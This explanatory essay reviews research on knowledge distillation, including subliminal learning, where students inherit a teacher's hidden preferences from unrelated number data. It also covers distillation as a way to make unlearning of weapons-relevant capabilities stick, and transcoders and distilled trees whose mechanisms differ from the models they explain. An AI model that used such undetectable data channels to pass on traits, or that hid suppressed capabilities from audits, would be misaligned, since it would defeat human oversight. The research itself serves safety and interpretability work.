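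These networks are tiny by current standards, and simplifying several components at once might cause larger losses. Fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might reduce those losses, but the method would still discard a feature that accounts for little of the variation, even if it matters for generalisation. Friedman and colleagues compare their results with a 2019 finding by Hooker and colleagues that pruning an image classifier (removing some of its weights) selectively harms performance on a subset of images that people also tend to find difficult. More recent measurements of fidelity on rare groups seem scarce.

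### Students that could match the teacher but don't

A student can also disagree with its teacher on the inputs it was fitted on. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so the approximation error was zero. A small network with enough distillation data matched its teacher on over 99% of test images of handwritten digits. A larger network matched its teacher on fewer than 80% of CIFAR-100 test photographs, even with 50,000 extra synthetic images.

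In this experiment, more data raised agreement on the test images but made the teacher harder to match on the distillation data, where agreement fell to 95%, and to 60% with heavy distortions of the training images. Longer training helped only a little. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

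The cause was computation error, the part of the error due to imperfect search. Stanton and colleagues showed this by starting the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training ended at a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but at 37.5% the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. A good solution therefore existed, but ordinary training found it only from a nearby starting point. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, with test agreement of 77.1% against 77.2% for an unrelated random start.

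With little distillation data, the CIFAR-100 student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as it learned to match the teacher more closely. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) cites these experiments to support its theoretical claim that a student can move closer to its teacher without getting better at the task.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

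Some students acquire behaviour that their training data don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the model on only those numbers, without the instruction, it also came to prefer owls.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, using cats as the preferred animal. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, it did so in 91.1%. After training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, the rate was 2.9%, so training on numbers did not by itself create the preference.

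A smaller experiment with handwritten digits makes the effect easier to analyse. Each network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise. In Li and colleagues' version, the student classified 75% of digits correctly, although it never saw a digit or a label in training. A student that started from different random weights scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

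### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the first step of this process. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core with a short calculation in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small step $\Delta_T$. For any set of inputs, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's step changes these outputs by approximately $J\Delta_T$.

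The student now takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$, its weights move by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two steps is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,(J\Delta_T)\cdot(J\Delta_T) = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

This is a sum of squares, one for each output on each input, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step leaves all these outputs unchanged. If the teacher's step reduced some loss by gradient descent, such as its error on digits, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it the same, to a first approximation. The inputs can be noise, because the proof does not depend on what they mean.

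For example, suppose a model has two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the teacher's step is $(0.2, 0.1)$. The teacher's output on the input $(1, -1)$ then rises by 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the student's step is $(0.1, -0.1)$, and the inner product of the two steps is $0.02 - 0.01 = 0.01$, the square of 0.1.

The student's second weight has moved away from the teacher's, so a trait that depended only on that weight would weaken. The theorem covers the loss that the teacher's step reduced, not every trait that the step changed. Transfer between language models is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students whose teachers had a favourite animal, city or colour also came to prefer similar ones, and their preference for these often increased more than their preference for the teacher's favourite.

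The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. The student's derivatives then form another matrix $J'$, and the product $(J'\Delta_T)\cdot(J\Delta_T)$ can be negative. The student's step also has to correct differences between the two models' outputs that existed before the teacher was trained, and these contain no information about what the teacher learned.

How much the student learns depends on how strongly the teacher's changes show in the chosen outputs. Li and colleagues found that digit accuracy rose sharply as they added extra outputs, starting from one, and levelled off between five and ten. Noise images worked better than real digits. With language models, random numbers transferred the preference for cats best (90.8%), followed by gibberish (63.1%) and answers to medical questions (34.3%).

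### From one small step to many

The theorem covers one small step by each model, whereas real training takes many. Li and colleagues split the student's later steps into three parts. One still has the sum-of-squares form, one comes from changes in the derivatives, and one comes from the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the last two average out over time, but they don't prove it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that the trait moves in the teacher's direction if the accumulated signal exceeds the accumulated noise. This follows directly from adding up the steps, so the difficulty is in determining when the condition holds.

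Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the signal in 100 runs of the digit experiment by comparing the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. The students still reached an average accuracy of 55%.

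They then removed the shared component from each step where the gradients agreed. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. Two students can therefore match their teacher almost equally well on their training inputs but differ greatly in what else they have learned. A milder countermeasure, which kept the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

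Zhang and Chen found that students improved as the teacher moved further from their shared starting point and its signal grew, then got worse once the teacher had moved too far for the first-order approximation to hold. This may be why sharing initial weights didn't help Stanton and colleagues' students, whose teachers had trained for a long time. Another possible reason is that the study measured overall agreement, whereas subliminal learning requires only a small, steady movement in one direction.

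Ordinary outputs can transmit much less than the extra ones. Zhang and Chen trained networks on images of digits and clothing, then trained them further, as teachers, to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started as the networks from before this further training and learned to match the teachers' digit outputs on images of digits. A very narrow student picked up about 41% of its teacher's rate of confusion, wider ones picked up less, and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none. Simulated quantum networks picked up 95%.

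### Which traits pass between language models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single steering vector, a fixed list of values added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and training on the numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of the effect.

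This account predicts which traits will pass to students. The researchers extracted a vector for each of 16 animals and added it to the original model. For four animals, the vector did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not acquire any of these four preferences. The account also suggests why transfer between different models usually fails, since a vector's side effects on number sequences depend on the model.

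Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found less uniform results in two other models. Students acquired the teacher's preference whether the researchers had created it with a steering vector or an instruction, but they imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had used one. The two papers also measured activations at different places in the text, so their results may not directly contradict each other.

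Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives. The increase suggests that the signal relies largely on accidental connections inside the model, which a person reading the data has no way to recognise.

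### Why so many examples are needed

In the theorem, the student's first step is $J^\top J\Delta_T$, which generally points in a different direction from $\Delta_T$. It exaggerates the changes that strongly affect the outputs and nearly misses those that barely affect them. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, show how repeated steps correct this distortion. They study a student that learns only a steering vector, and replace $J^\top J$ with a similar matrix $F$ suited to probabilities. In a direction where $F$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, which measures how strongly the direction affects the outputs, $k$ steps of size $\eta$ recover a share

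$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the teacher's vector. If $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, ten steps recover 65%. If $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, ten steps recover 1%, and it takes a thousand to reach 63%.

Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities (soft labels) recovered its vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences. Those trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled fell well short, even with tens of thousands of sequences. Sampling adds random error, whose variance along each direction approaches $1/(N\lambda)$ after many steps, for $N$ sampled tokens. The directions that take longest to recover, where $\lambda$ is smallest, are therefore also the noisiest.

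Training on sampled tokens should therefore stop before noise starts to move the student away from the teacher. With 500 sequences, the student's vector was closest to the teacher's after 100 updates and then moved away. With 8,000 sequences, it was closest after 880 updates. New samples from the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts, so the gain came from averaging out noise over more samples rather than from more varied prompts. The analysis treats $F$ as constant and the trait as a single vector, and ordinary training may behave differently.

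New examples also matter more than repetition in ordinary training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on 100,000 different examples with plain gradient descent passed on a preference for cats, but repeating 10,000 examples for the same number of steps did not. This qualifies what Blank and colleagues found, which was that transfer required an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. They also saw transfer only under low-rank training, which restricts how a model's weights can change. In the 2026 experiments, low ranks worked much better than high ones with 10,000 examples, but the rank hardly mattered with 500,000.

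More data doesn't always strengthen the transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect grew from 3.2 percentage points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000 in one setting, but did not grow in some others.

### Capabilities that stay behind

A student can also fail to inherit a capability that its teacher still has. Developers sometimes train a language model to suppress a dangerous capability, but brief further training can bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student would inherit the suppressed capability.

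Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs. All three now behaved almost identically. But when the researchers trained each on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. Its weights had kept much of its knowledge of Korean even though its outputs no longer showed it.

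In practice, no English-only model would be available to copy, so the researchers suppressed Korean with three standard methods and distilled each suppressed model into a student with fresh random weights. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. Suppressing multiplication and division gave similar results, although one method did less well. Its teacher could still solve 6.8% of these problems, against 1.3% for the best method, and a student can copy any ability its teacher still shows.

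A student that starts partway between the suppressed model and random weights gets part of the resistance to relearning the suppressed capability. When researchers did more damage to the suppressed model's weights before retraining it on the outputs it gave before the damage, it relearned the capability more slowly, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the computing. A milder version, tested on a larger model and on knowledge relevant to weapons, also slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average.

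These results are compatible with subliminal learning because the students have different starting weights. In subliminal learning, the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, so small changes in the outputs push its weights in the teacher's direction. A student with fresh random weights lacks this shared starting point. It learns what the outputs show, and a well-suppressed capability hardly affects them. The formerly bilingual model had the capability in its weights from the start, and training it to match outputs that no longer showed the capability did little to erase it. The theorem gives no assurance that a student reusing the teacher's original random weights would lose a capability, so a developer who wants to remove one has reason to draw new weights.

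The theorem doesn't apply to a decision tree, because the tree shares no weights with the bank's network. A hidden bias in the network can reach the tree only by changing the network's answers on the applications used to fit the tree. This protects a bank that wants to replace the network, but it limits what an auditor can learn about what the network could do. If a model had a suppressed capability that a little further training could restore, an interpretable student would describe the model's present behaviour and omit that capability.

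## Does a student that matches the teacher's outputs show how the teacher works?

Suppose the bank's network approves exactly those applicants who earn more than 30,000 and have never missed a payment. One tree splits on income first and checks payments only for people who earn enough. Another splits on payments first. Both have three leaves and match the network on every possible application. But if someone has a low income and a missed payment, the first tree refuses them for low income and the second for the missed payment. The network might use a third method, such as giving one point for each condition met and approving everyone with two points. All three methods give the same decisions, so no number of queries can reveal which one the network uses.

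So even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the student works the way the teacher does. If the two conditions are independent and equally common, the two trees' first splits lower the impurity by the same amount, so chance variation in the sample determines which tree the bank's software grows.

### Would a new sample select the same student?

Two students are more often nearly tied than exactly tied. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how many inputs it takes for a new sample to select the same one again. Suppose tree A has a lower average loss than tree B on $n$ inputs, by a gap of $d$. A second sample of the same size will give a slightly different gap. Both measurements are noisy, so the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the two trees' difference in loss on a single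 input. The probability that B wins on the second sample is below $\alpha$ if

$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for $\alpha = 5\%$.

For example, suppose on 2% of applicants only tree A disagrees with the network, and on 2.5% only tree B does. The gap is half a percentage point, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.045, and the bank needs about 9,700 applications. If the gap were ten times smaller, the bank would need nearly a million. With more than two students, the probabilities that each rival wins must sum to less than $\alpha$.

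Zhou and colleagues' procedure starts with 1,000 synthetic inputs and generates more until this condition holds or the number reaches 100,000. In one experiment, the teacher was a random forest trained on 961 mammography cases, and the students were trees of depth at most 3. The researchers distilled the same forest 100 times and counted two trees as the same if they split on the same features in the same places. With 1,000 inputs, the most common tree appeared in 44% of runs. Of the four most common trees, two split first on whether the tumour had an irregular shape and two on whether it had a clearly defined margin. With the full procedure, all 100 runs produced the same tree. On a second data set, of 569 breast tumours, the most common tree's share of runs rose from 11% to 94%. On that data set, the procedure didn't help with trees of depth 7, because too many of them performed almost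 equally well.

As the number of inputs grows, a student's fidelity can stop improving long before its structure becomes stable. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) describes a method that generates enough inputs at each split to make that split stable. In a simulation with five features, the trees agreed with their teacher on about 95% of inputs, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million inputs per split changed this little. But all 100 runs gave the same structure only when the limit was a million.

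Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove that a distilled tree's split approaches the best split as the sample grows, if there is a single best split. If several are equally good, the choice can keep changing however large the sample is. They call this split oscillation and consider it rare in practice, but even near ties make the required sample enormous. Their algorithm fits each split about 100 times on new samples and keeps the most common result. In a simulation with nine splits, eight used the same feature in every repetition and the ninth did so in 97%.

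When the teacher is smooth, the error in a split's threshold shrinks more slowly than the $1/n$ rate Lu and Lee state. Their proof weights each sampled point by its distance from the previous one, which standard splitting criteria don't do. For the teacher $f(x) = x$ on inputs between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0.5. With 1,000 points, the fitted threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.009, while Lu and Lee's 95% confidence interval extends only 0.0015 either way. The $1/n$ rate holds if the teacher's output jumps at the threshold, as in the step function they used to test the interval.

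A stable student can still have the wrong mechanism. With enough samples, the method will choose tree A over tree B every time even if tree A's loss is only slightly lower, and that difference reveals almost nothing about how the network works. These methods also keep the teacher fixed, although another teacher trained on the same data may lead to a different tree. Lu and Lee distilled two models of Boston house prices, a random forest and a support vector machine. The random forest's tree relied most on residents' social status, the number of rooms and air pollution, while the support vector machine's tree relied most on social status, crime and the number of rooms. Lu and Lee consider both interpretations valid and suggest choosing the one that suits the client's interests. Their advice makes sense if each tree describes its own teacher, but it gives little reason to believe that either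 tree shows what determines house prices.

### Replacing the layers of a language model

A tree replaces the whole teacher. To study the steps inside a language model, researchers instead replace parts of its layers with simpler students. Most layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that takes the model's activations as input and adds its output to them. Its neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a student that imitates an MLP using many more units, called features, than the MLP has neurons. Only a few features are active on any given input, and people can often tell what each one represents.

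Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat y_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh(c\,\|W_{\ell,i}\|\,a_{\ell,i})$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y_\ell$ is the transcoder's approximation of it. Feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ has activation $a_{\ell,i}$, and $W_{\ell,i}$ contains its output weights for all the layers it writes to. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ control the penalty. Since $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features.

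A replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of those of all the MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the result. Errors build up from layer to layer because each replaced layer receives activations that earlier replacements have changed slightly.

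A model that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's at every layer and token, and add these differences back as constants. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations fixed at their values from that run. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

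The corrections would guarantee this match even for a transcoder that always outputs zero, since they would then contain the MLPs' entire output, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is any good. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the local model by changing the original model's activations in the direction of a feature and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. They call the extent to which the two models respond alike "mechanistic faithfulness." The responses generally agreed in direction and rough size, with some deviations. Like a tangent line, the local model is exact at one point and may be wrong further away. It also doesn't explain the corrections or the reasons for the attention patterns.

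### How a transcoder can match outputs by another route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how such a difference in mechanism can arise in a single layer. The original layer outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, which it computes as

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each input is either zero or a random number between $-1$ and $1$. A transcoder trained on such data finds almost exactly these two features for each input.

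Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are now learned constants. Its ordinary features for the first three inputs shifted so that they no longer activate on $p$. The original layer does not treat $p$ differently from any other input.

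The training objective favours this shortcut. Both versions give the correct output on $p$, so the first part of the loss is the same, but the memorised version uses one active feature where the original's mechanism uses three, which makes its penalty about a third as large. Memorisation therefore requires both a repeated data point and a penalty on active features, and Olah found that its strength depended on the product of the two.

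The two mechanisms produce different outputs near $p$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and only the memorised feature is active. If the third input falls from 1 to 0.9, the original's first three outputs are 1, 1 and 0.9, but the transcoder's are all 0.9.

Olah proposes matching derivatives as well as outputs. In the original, changing one input affects only the corresponding output, whereas in the memorised version it affects all three. The derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, and Olah adds the squared difference between the two models' Jacobians to the loss. Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so the method compares their effects on random directions, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three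 inputs remained slightly distorted.

Olah describes these results as very preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder could match the derivatives using features that have large weights but are barely active, and so add little to the penalty. In a real model, a concept may also be spread over ten neurons that help represent other concepts, so the Jacobian contains small side effects that a readable student should not copy. Derivatives also can't distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function everywhere, like the bank's two trees. They help here because the memorised feature gives wrong outputs close to a point where its output is right.

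### Two steps turned into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example in which the student's outputs match the teacher's on every possible input. The teacher is a hand-built network with two layers and four true-or-false inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It outputs "true" if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second combines the results.

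A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detect one of the four input combinations with the answer "yes", and write the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. The transcoder works like a lookup table, which makes the final answer appear to come straight from the inputs.

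We can see the difference by setting the intermediate results to zero. The original's final answer then always becomes "no", while the transcoder's answer stays the same because its first-layer features write it directly.

Again, the penalty is lower for the shortcut. Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, a feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the loss, however many layers it writes to. Even before $\tanh$ levels off, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined weight vector of length 2, whereas the lengths for four separate features add up to 4. Cross-layer features are useful when several layers gradually build up the same concept, but the loss doesn't distinguish that case from a chain of separate steps. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer, kept the two steps in this example. Per-layer transcoders aren't always faithful either,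 since Olah's unfaithful transcoder was one.

The paper also found that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest very different mechanisms in real language models. When a model completed a well-known software licence, the per-layer version suggested that it used general grammatical features with some memorisation, while the cross-layer version suggested almost pure memorisation. The true mechanism is unknown, so this disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong.

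### Explanations as answers to causal questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by more than its outputs. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the large number of measurements found apparent brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures.

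The paper treats an explanation as a student that must answer questions about the teacher, including causal ones such as "what would the output be if this activation were zero?" To specify the task, a researcher chooses a distribution $\mu$ over questions, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\,[D(\text{teacher's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)]$$

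If every question has the form "what is the output for input $x$?" and $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the ordinary fidelity error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher chooses to ignore.

In the paper's smallest example, two components $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Suppose $X$ is 1 for a bank applicant who has defaulted before, and an output of 1 means refusal. An explanation is a subset of the components, with the rest fixed at zero, so intervening on a component outside the subset does not change the explanation's output.

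| Question | Teacher | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| What if $A$ is set to 0? | $X$ | **0** | $X$ | $X$ |
| What if $A$ is set to 1? | 1 | 1 | **$X$** | 1 |
| What if $B$ is set to 0? | $X$ | $X$ | **0** | $X$ |
| What if $B$ is set to 1? | 1 | **$X$** | 1 | 1 |

Wrong answers are in bold. On the first question alone, three explanations are perfect, so the task isn't identifiable. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help, because "only $A$" and "only $B$" are the same size and symmetric. Adding the other questions leaves "$A$ and $B$" as the only perfect explanation.

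More data on the same questions would not have removed this ambiguity. The paper recommends reporting all explanations that remain equally good instead of picking one. It also recommends applying the same method to networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism. In one test, linear classifiers trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer. But they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on randomly initialised copies of BERT.

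The framework leaves researchers to choose which questions to ask. Different choices can lead to different best explanations, so a researcher could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper recommends that researchers state their choice openly. It also acknowledges that no one yet knows which interventions are enough for large networks, where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts.

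### When a faithfulness score favours the worse explanation

Researchers already use interventions to score circuits, which are subsets of a model's own components and connections thought to produce a particular behaviour. They replace all signals from outside the circuit with zeros, averages or signals from another prompt, then measure how close the output probabilities stay to the intact model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size and found that the one with the better score was often worse at reproducing the behaviour on separate prompts. In most cases, reproducing the behaviour meant giving the same answer as the intact model.

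The pairs came from four automatic search methods applied to four language tasks, such as predicting which of two people a sentence will name next. With signals from other prompts as replacements, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the separate prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Geng and colleagues found the same problem when they made random edits to published circuits instead of searching. On a task about completing a year, the higher-scoring circuit was the worse one in 4.4% of these pairs with signals from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs where this happened with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit's performance was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's.

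Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit can then score well because it works well on unusual inputs, even if the model doesn't normally use it. When the researchers restored selected original signals, 96 of 100 wrong rankings reversed. They had chosen these 100 cases for the test, so the figure doesn't show how often this explanation applies.

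Some wrong rankings are unsurprising, because the score compares probabilities while the check mostly compares final answers. The check also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not whether the circuit is the model's true mechanism. A score that often fails to find the circuit that behaves more like the model is also weak evidence about mechanisms.

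### When a student with the wrong mechanism is good enough

A student with the wrong mechanism can still make good predictions. The bank can use either of the two trees at the start of this section if it only wants to forecast how many applicants its network will refuse next month. It can also use either tree to find groups that the network refuses unusually often, as long as it has checked the tree's fidelity within those groups. These uses depend only on outputs, and the bank can test them on fresh applications. The forecast may still fail if the population changes.

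The mechanism also matters less if the bank discards the network and lets the tree make the decisions. As *Approximation Trees* points out, the tree can then reasonably serve as the explanation for each decision, even if chance partly determined its structure. The paper describes such a tree for a depression questionnaire with 88 questions. The tree needs at most five of them and agreed with the original model about 90% of the time. The same structure appeared in 86 of 100 runs. A clinic that uses this tree for a first screening doesn't need to know how the original model worked, but it does need to check the tree against actual diagnoses.

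An applicant who asks whether a higher income would change the decision doesn't need to know the mechanism either, because the bank can run its network on the altered application. But the reason shown by one tree can mislead an applicant who thinks it is the only obstacle. If someone has a low income and a missed payment, the first tree shows only the low income as the reason, even though the bank would still refuse them after a pay rise.

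Engineers who want to change the network do need to know its actual mechanism. Suppose they want it to stop refusing people because of old defaults. The explanation "only $A$" predicts every decision correctly, but if they rely on it and disable $A$, the network will still refuse the same people through $B$.
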